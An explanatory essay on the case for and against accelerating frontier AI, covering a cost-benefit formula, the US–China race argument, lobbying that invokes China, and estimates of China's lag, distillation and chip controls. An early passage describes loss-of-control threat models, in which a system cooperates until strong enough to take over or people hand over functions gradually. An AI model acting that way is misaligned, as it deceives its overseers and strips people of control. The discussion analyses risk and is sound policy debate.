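# Arguments for and against accelerating AI development: rivalry with China, profit, climate and life extension

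## What does it mean to accelerate AI, and what would justify it?

Accelerating AI development means deliberately making the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems grow faster than they otherwise would. Governments, companies and philosophers have defended it on four main grounds. They argue that if the United States slows down, China may take the lead in a technology of great military and economic weight, and that more capable AI earns profits and raises economic growth. They also argue that it could help stop climate change and bring forward cures for disease, perhaps even for ageing, in time for people who would otherwise die waiting. One counterargument to all four is that political choices made now may shape the future more than speculation about what AI systems will be able to do in the distant future.

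In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked the AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### What people want to speed up

People often mean different things by "accelerating" AI. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and a company speeds up the frontier when it trains a better model sooner than it otherwise would have. A hospital that starts reading its scans with last year's model speeds up adoption without advancing the frontier. Building more data centres can do either, since the same chips can train new models or run existing ones for more customers.

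Frontier progress and adoption can move at very different speeds. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Hassabis, said in an interview in *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026) that the frontier was accelerating "really, really fast" but that the rollout would take a while because firms have to work out how to reorganise around the technology. He recalled that people had long ago promised driverless taxis everywhere.

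Many calls for speed are about adopting AI or building the infrastructure for it. In Andreessen and Girishankar's *American Dynamism* (2026), a recorded conversation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says many of the biggest barriers to progress lie in regulation, policy and infrastructure. Removing those barriers would bring AI into more clinics and law firms and put more power stations next to data centres, whether or not the next model came sooner. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was talking about construction when he praised "the single largest infrastructure buildout in human history" at the White House, as quoted in Mint's *Trump signs 'morally binding' agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026).

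The difference matters because evidence for one kind of speed is easy to pass off as evidence for another. If an existing model catches tumours that doctors miss, that is a reason to install it in more hospitals, but it is a reason to hurry the next model only if that model would catch tumours this one cannot. Because acceleration in the strict sense concerns only the frontier, a person can consistently oppose it and still want today's AI in every clinic by next year.

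### Where the frontier is heading, and how fast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experts reserve the term for AI that exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, so the government's term now covers even ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts tax forms. The order binds only the executive branch, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* (2026) explains, and the legal definition of AI that Congress passed in 2020 still stands.

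Advocates of caution worry most about loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Amadori and colleagues describe sudden versions, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough to take over, and gradual ones, in which people hand over one economic or political function after another until they have none left.

AI development could be slowed by pausing or by pacing. A pause is a temporary halt to training or deploying more capable models. Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under this proposal, companies would take the time they need to make models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

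AI progress is already fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled human. Amadori and colleagues (2025) cited METR research in which this length doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That raises a year's growth in task length from a little over threefold to about tenfold, so a year gained or lost is a much bigger step in capability than it used to be.

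Mathematics gives another measure. *AI #196* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Amodei says a sharp speed-up began around the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

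### Who argues for speed

The best-known popular version of the modern case for accelerating AI is Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He promises a patient AI tutor for every child, new medicines and protection from the climate crisis. He recommends letting companies build AI as fast and as aggressively as they like, and stopping large firms from writing rules that only they can meet (Guzman, 2023). He grants that AI makes crime easier, but argues that it will also help people defend themselves. The essay ends on China, with the line "We win, they lose." Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI companies, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

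That October, Andreessen went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023) and called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented a form of murder.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has devoted much of its effort to the dangers of AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), one of the founding texts, argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture energy and turn it into entropy, and that life is one result. It argues that intelligence helps living things find more energy, and that markets do the same for a civilisation by moving resources to whoever uses them well. Regulators, according to the text,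 cannot model anything so complicated, and they suppress the variety that selection needs. It concludes that people should let the process run and help it along.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, an outcome isn't good just because physics favours it. One reader replied to the *Notes* by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because decay, too, is the will of the universe. Second, selection works when some variants fail and others survive, so it offers little protection against a failure that kills everyone. Some of the movement's founders are also less attached to human survival than most of their readers will be. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

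Accelerationist conclusions have spread in politics, though few politicians talk about entropy. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* (2026), a Spanish survey of the camps, credits the investor David Sacks with carrying accelerationist ideas into the White House. It also reports that a political fund had raised more than $75 million to oppose AI regulation, with backing from Andreessen's firm and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, whose chief executive supports pacing. The US government had made speed official policy in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, which presents AI as a race to win. Some philosophers instead count the deaths that delay would cause, as Nick Bostrom does in a model of when to build superintelligence.

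### The common form of the arguments

The four arguments can be written in the same form. If faster frontier progress brings a benefit *t* years sooner, and that benefit is worth *B* per year, acceleration gains at most *B × t*.

Usually it gains less, because better AI is only part of what the good thing is waiting for. A drug needs clinical trials and a wind farm needs permits. So let *m*, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the good that really depends on faster frontier progress. On the other side, let *p* be the probability of catastrophe that the extra speed adds, and *L* the loss if it happens, in the same units as *B*. Speeding up is worth it if

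**B × t × m > p × L**

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the largest added risk worth taking, which is *B × t × m / L*.

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. New medicines would save 10 million lives a year. Acceleration brings them forward by two years, and half of the benefit depends on the frontier, so the expected gain is 10 million × 2 × 0.5, or 10 million lives. A catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and acceleration raises its probability by a tenth of a percentage point, so the expected loss is 8 million lives. The gain slightly exceeds the loss, but small changes to *m* or *p* would reverse that result.

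| Invented case | m | p | Gain in lives | Expected loss in lives | Speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1% | 10 million | 8 million | Yes |
| Trials and permits matter more | 0.2 | 0.1% | 4 million | 8 million | No |
| Speed is riskier | 0.5 | 0.2% | 10 million | 16 million | No |
| Both lower | 0.2 | 0.04% | 4 million | 3.2 million | Yes |

The break-even risk is 0.125% if *m* is 0.5 and 0.05% if *m* is 0.2. Nobody can estimate the danger of advanced AI to within a fraction of a percentage point, so the formula cannot settle the matter with numbers like these. But it can show which input a given argument relies on.

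The result also depends on whether we count lives or years of life. The table counts every life equally, whether the medicine saves a child or gives an 85-year-old a few more years. If each patient gains 10 years and each victim of the catastrophe loses 40, the starting case becomes 100 million years of life gained against 320 million lost, and accelerating does more harm than good. *L* is much larger still for anyone who also counts the future generations who would never be born. It is smaller for an effective accelerationist who thinks that conscious machines could carry on in humanity's place.

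Much of the disagreement among experts is about these inputs. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks but neither ends civilisation nor lets one country overpower the rest, so *p* is close to zero and the case for speed depends on how large *B* and *m* are. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so *p* is large and *L* is nearly everything. Under the dominance doctrine, the builders keep control and whoever builds superintelligence first gains overwhelming power over everyone else, so the catastrophe to avoid is coming second.

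People disagree less about *B* than one might expect. Amodei, who wants to slow down, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of an illness that became curable only a few years later. A supporter of pacing can accept that people will die because of a delay and still think the added risk of going faster outweighs those deaths.

The formula adds up gains and losses without accounting for who receives them. Shareholders collect most of the profit from a faster model and patients get the medicine, but the risk of catastrophe falls on everybody, including people who will never own a share or see a specialist. The formula also leaves out who is entitled to take that risk. Six technology executives signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, but it is voluntary and has no penalties for breaking it, according to Hindustan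 Times. Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police".

Estimates of the danger vary so widely that choosing a single value for *p* largely determines whether acceleration seems justified. Many effective accelerationists put the danger close to zero. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, speaks of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026). Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks forecasters have recently changed their minds too much.

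The value of *p* may also depend on how people build and govern AI. Amodei (2026) argues this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". If so, two years of acceleration with careful testing would carry a different *p* from two years without it. Delay likewise lowers the risk only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then.

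*p* also depends on what rivals do. If a careful developer slows down and a careless one gets there first, the world may end up in more danger. In that case the extra speed may reduce risk, which would make *p* negative, and acceleration would pass the test however small its other benefits. Amodei makes a version of this argument against a full pause, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

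## Why do governments and companies say that rivalry with China requires speed?

Amodei's objection to a full pause is one version of the race argument: the claim that a country must develop AI faster because a rival will otherwise gain a dangerous lead. For American politicians and companies, the rival is China. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it decisive military or economic power.
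2. An authoritarian state with that power would be a grave danger to everyone else.
3. China will not hold back, whatever the United States does.
4. The American lead is short.
5. So if the United States slows down, it risks losing the lead and everything that depends on it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add a usually unstated premise, that people can build such AI soon. If the decisive technology were fifty years away, nobody would need to hurry now.

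### The case for each premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest defence of the claim about decisive power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he starts with the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided munitions and sensors. He then argues that billions of automated researchers could make a century of military progress in under a decade. At that rate, a country two or three years ahead in superintelligence would be as far ahead in weapons as the coalition was in Iraq.

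A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer, even if its conventional weapons are outdated. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this deterrent by locating submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for every missile. He thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI takes over AI research, because the leader's progress would speed up before its rival's. People who hold this view speak of a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as one large enough for "complete world domination".

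This is the most speculative part of the argument. Nobody has seen weapons research run at ten times its normal speed, and much of it consists of building and testing physical things.

In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch worry simply that the country with transformative AI would grow faster. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 10% a year while the other grew by 3% (invented figures), the first would be nearly twice the size of the second after ten years. Prasad and Welch point to the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan began with better-run and better-equipped forces but lost to Allied industry. American car makers helped to build the Allies' tanks and aircraft. In this argument, AI matters for the same reason that car factories did, and no single invention has to be decisive.

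The premise about authoritarian power starts from the fact that dictatorships need people to do the watching and arresting. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, that powerful AI may remove that limit. It cites Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner adds that perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would end coups and uprisings, so a dictatorship might never fall. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also worries that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would risk losing control of AI in ways that American companies are trying to prevent.

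Most of this reasoning applies to any government. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. It would also be hard to correct the mistakes of an American president who had an obedient robot army. In Fox News' *We could win the AI war*, a security commentator who supports the race warns that once systems are built to compete with Beijing, officials could use them against Americans.

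NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, stating the third premise: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Aschenbrenner made the same case in 2024 as a forecast. He thought the Chinese leadership did not yet recognize the importance of AGI and would make an extraordinary effort once it did. He argued that China could outbuild the United States, having added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total, and could steal algorithms or finished models from badly guarded American laboratories. He expected no treaty to hold, because each side would fear that the other was about to break it and reach superintelligence first.

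Some Chinese statements fit this view. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said in September 2026 that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". But Gao's position does not give him the power to set Chinese policy, and China could want to prevent other countries from achieving dominance without seeking it for itself.

Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimated America's AI lead over China at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Chhabra thinks that is long enough to matter, since a country could have the better hacking tools for those months. Prasad and Welch worry about the moment when the lead disappears. Leaders who expect their position to worsen sometimes decide to fight while they can, as Japan did in 1941. If China caught up temporarily and expected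 to fall behind again, Xi Jinping might see a last chance to take Taiwan. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could also make Beijing think its chance was running out. If so, a bigger lead does not reliably make war less likely.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't imply that the United States must accelerate, because a country can also keep its lead by slowing its rival down. Anthropic mainly wants to slow China down. It argues that stricter controls on chips, and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that advanced chips, and the tools for making them, were the most important thing the US could control. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down too, as long as the delay is no longer than their lead.

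Aschenbrenner himself wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it has time to slow down. He imagines American developers delaying for six months, at the most dangerous point, to make sure they can control what they have built. They could do that with a two-year lead but probably wouldn't dare if they were only two months ahead. But a government that treats every delay as a defeat can't use its lead this way.

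In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a longer-term plan in which a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that stop opposing them. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues), in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

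### How the argument entered US policy

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute says the defeat galvanised China. Within two months the State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* describing a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

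Technology companies soon also used the plan to argue against restrictions on their work. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

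Meanwhile, Washington came to see China as its main rival overall. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion dates this change to the first Trump administration's strategy documents of 2017 and 2018, and sees the Biden years as a continuation. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China.

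According to Transformer, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, officials began to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

Donald Trump continued to treat AI as a race with China but changed the policy. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited it as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order. The AI Action Plan, released that July, calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American technology. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't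 Be Won by the Best Model*, the Pentagon adopted a strategy in January 2026 based on the principle that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly.

By September 2026 senior US officials were making the argument in absolute terms. Bessent said on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and the US defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Five days later Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He posted the line again on 21 September, then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any global scheme to control AI, as Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat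 China* (2026) reports.

### What companies have used it for

Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper about lobbying, which the article's author wrote with the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. They collected cases in which companies invoked China and compared them with what the companies were asking for.

| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
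| Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials in 2017 | It had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, to a House subcommittee | It was spending three times as much on AI as the US | More military spending on AI |
| A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California bill, SB 1047, would let it take the lead | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests before release |
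| American Edge Project, funded by Meta, 2025 | Differing state laws would let it surge ahead | No patchwork of state AI laws |
| OpenAI, commenting on the AI Action Plan, 2025 | American AI must prevail over authoritarian AI | Data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls |

One of the officials who heard Altman's pitch later concluded that his talk of a Chinese project was just a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

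These cases show that the argument is adaptable, but not that it changed many decisions. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but it might have done so without any lobbying. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks that helped shape Biden's approach to China.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He argues that people in Washington and Silicon Valley assumed China was racing them to AGI when its government was mostly trying to spread AI through industry. The fiction is dangerous because it can come true if each country speeds up in the belief that the other is already racing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, saw a small example of this at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, when a Chinese participant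 complained that the Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He objects instead to the claim that a race for that advantage was already under way. Even if Americans did invent the race, China may have joined it since.

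The usual reply to the lobbying research is that a person can profit from an argument and still be right. The dispute over selling chips to China supports this reply. Nvidia wants to make the sales and Anthropic wants to stop them. Both companies cite the race, and both would gain from getting their way, Nvidia through sales and Anthropic through weaker competitors, so we can't tell from the profit motive which of them is right.

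*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) alludes to a precedent for the race argument. In the late 1950s, American politicians and arms makers warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Many people gained from the warning, but it was satellite photographs that discredited it, by showing how few missiles the Soviets had. Each premise of the race argument likewise needs to be checked against evidence.

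### Does dropping safeguards make a country safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI raises real national security problems but asks whether deregulation solves them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed always helps a country's security more than removing any risk through oversight. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives came close to writing this belief into law when it passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban never took effect.

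Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down, and the country is safer on balance. He rejects all three claims. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He also cites research on environmental rules, which finds that their effects on competitiveness are generally small and that they sometimes prompt companies to innovate. On safety, he argues that without rules, propaganda and cyberattacks first become easier, modestly funded groups later get help with biological weapons, and countries finally rush to deploy AGI that they cannot control. Because every country reasons the same way, he argues, all of them end up more exposed.

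Abiri takes a short American lead to mean that speed gains very little, while Bessent would take it to mean that the United States cannot spare a month. They disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. The percentages are weak evidence of the lead's size, because a gap in test scores shrinks whenever both sides approach full marks.

The claim that rules would barely affect the race is stronger for some rules than for others. Requiring companies to test models before release would slow them far less than halting training. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, against a tenfold American advantage in computing power. The estimate is rough, but the effect would have to be many times larger to change the outcome. Car-emission standards are weaker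 evidence for the claim, because nobody feared that a rival with looser standards would dominate the world.

Abiri's point about safety has become harder to dismiss. If a country builds the strongest models but guards them badly, its adversaries can use them too. According to Business Standard, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people in China, Russia and Iran, among others, had used its model Claude in operations that included hacking and surveillance. Anthropic also described five cases in which users' work could have supported biological weapons.

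### What would winning consist of?

Trump's slogan doesn't specify what there is to win. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, but Lawfare points out that AI has no endpoint equivalent to planting a flag on the Moon. For David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Anthropic avoids the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest over who has the most capable models, who adopts them best at home, who supplies the rest of the world, and who stays politically stable through the upheaval.

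Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races, which somebody wins for good, from indefinite ones, in which competitors must continually work to stay ahead. They put AI in the second group, along with the naval race before the First World War. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany built its own, and neither gained an advantage that the other could not undo. In such a race, every month in the lead has some value, but losing is less final because a country that falls behind can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that without a decisive strategic advantage, losing "loses much of its anticipated horror". The risk of a reversible setback is a reason to compete hard, but a poor reason to accept a greater risk of irreversible catastrophe.

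The atomic bomb is the nearest precedent for a decisive lead. America's monopoly on it lasted four years, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes. The United States did not use those years to stop the Soviet programme by force. To dominate a rival, a country needs both a better weapon and leaders willing to use it, or threaten to, before the rival catches up.

A better model also does not give a country power by itself. Bauschard observes that AI-driven drones still need minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units that know how to use them. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects the countries that get new technology into wide use to benefit most, and these may not be the countries that invent it. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories, but people would first have to build a large number of robots.

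A lead of a few months might hardly matter in a war that depends on shipyards, but it could matter a great deal in cyber conflict, because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. Anthropic says that after it gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have found those bugs first.

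So the case for speed depends on what people mean by victory. The United States could pursue the victory David Sacks describes through faster adoption, by selling and installing the models it already has. Only a victory through superintelligence requires faster development at the frontier. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay on this point, because it warns that advanced AI might escape human control but, when discussing China, treats the same AI as a weapon that people can control.

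## How far behind is China, and would it overtake a slower United States?

China's published AI plans focus mostly on using the technology. The State Council followed its 2017 plan for world leadership with its "AI Plus" programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. Brookings notes that policymakers and most of the industry care more about making models efficient and getting AI widely used. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

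China's response to American chips also suggests that it isn't rushing to build superintelligence. In January 2026 the US approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the Chinese chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk. A government rushing to build superintelligence would probably have wanted those chips at once.

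American intelligence agencies concluded in their 2025 threat assessment, which Just Security quotes, that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. But a country could gain that influence by selling cheap models and robots, even if it didn't build AGI first.

Chinese companies are more explicit. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI. Anthropic's Fable was the most advanced American model available in June 2026, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match it in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

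*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judges that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Astral Codex Ten infers the same from China's apparent willingness to follow a year or two behind while it builds AI into factories, robots and drones, since leaders who expected superintelligence soon would find that delay alarming. China's leaders could still change their minds, and they are paying attention to AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls "his biggest speech on AI yet".

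### How large is the lead?

The usual estimate that China is about seven months behind comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch measures the gap as the time since the best American model last had the same score as that day's best Chinese model, or a lower one. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest gap was 14 months, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024. The shortest was four months, and the average up to December 2025 was seven.

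Epoch dates each model by its public release, which may understate the American lead. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis of how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its author would add about two months to the lead for this, though the analysis then uses six to seven months as its baseline.

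Epoch's figure measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. China may need more or less time than that to reach today's American level. The pseudonymous scaling01 adds in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies launch models only every few weeks or months, so progress comes in steps and any single measurement can be too high or too low.

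Estimates of China's lag fell and then rose during 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in the summer the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. By late November, after the US had tightened its chip rules and American companies had cracked down on copying, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible gap at up to nine months.

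Percentage gaps vary even more from one index to another. The 2026 Stanford AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard, according to War on the Rocks. On another index, cited by Tom's Hardware, the best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%. A lead in months is easier to interpret, but the same number of months can represent different amounts of capability. When the length of tasks that models could handle, as measured by METR, was doubling every seven months, a seven-month lead meant handling tasks twice as long. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it means handling tasks nearly four times as long.

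### Computing power and distillation

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months.

Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took, so what matters is the number of doublings. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each doubling worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, then

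**lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂ R**

IFP estimates that distillation cuts China's lag behind the United States from 13 months to about 6.5. That gain is equivalent to having four times as many chips. The remaining gap is close to what Epoch measures.

Toner (2026) told the Senate that distillation means prompting one AI model to produce outputs that can be used to train another. It saves effort because American developers now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. Someone who copies the finished solutions gets much of the benefit without having to run the failed attempts. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% (Hindustan Times,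 *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*).

Chinese companies appear to distill American models on a large scale. According to Toner, Anthropic first reported that three of them had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accuses, denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

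IFP's estimate has several weak points. The rate for converting computing power into months is uncertain, because Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years, while IFP's rate implies about 11 months. The evidence on distillation is also thin. DeepSeek's experiment involved a small model, and matching the frontier takes far more data, so the result may not apply to the strongest models. Saif Khan, another Washington researcher, also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has written for IFP, so his estimate is hardly independent.

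The calculation also barely accounts for anything else that helps China. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. A follower can also read about methods that already work, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, sometimes training theirs with several times less computing power. Epoch AI, which collected these cases, still doubts that such spillovers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

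ChinaTalk concludes that without any drafting China would be 13 to 14 months behind. Chan thinks distillation gets too much credit, because Chinese developers have published innovations that American researchers recognise as real. Both could be right, since Chinese researchers may be very inventive and still depend on American models for much of their speed, particularly as their published inventions help American companies too.

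### Chips and export controls

China is short of computing power largely because of export controls. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and since December 2024 the US has also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, the US now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. The rest used stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works.

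China gets much of its computing power from American chips. IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to chips rented in foreign data centres and another fifth to smuggling. In one smuggling case, people replaced the Nvidia labels on top chips with those of a made-up brand. Renting chips abroad was legal, and in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

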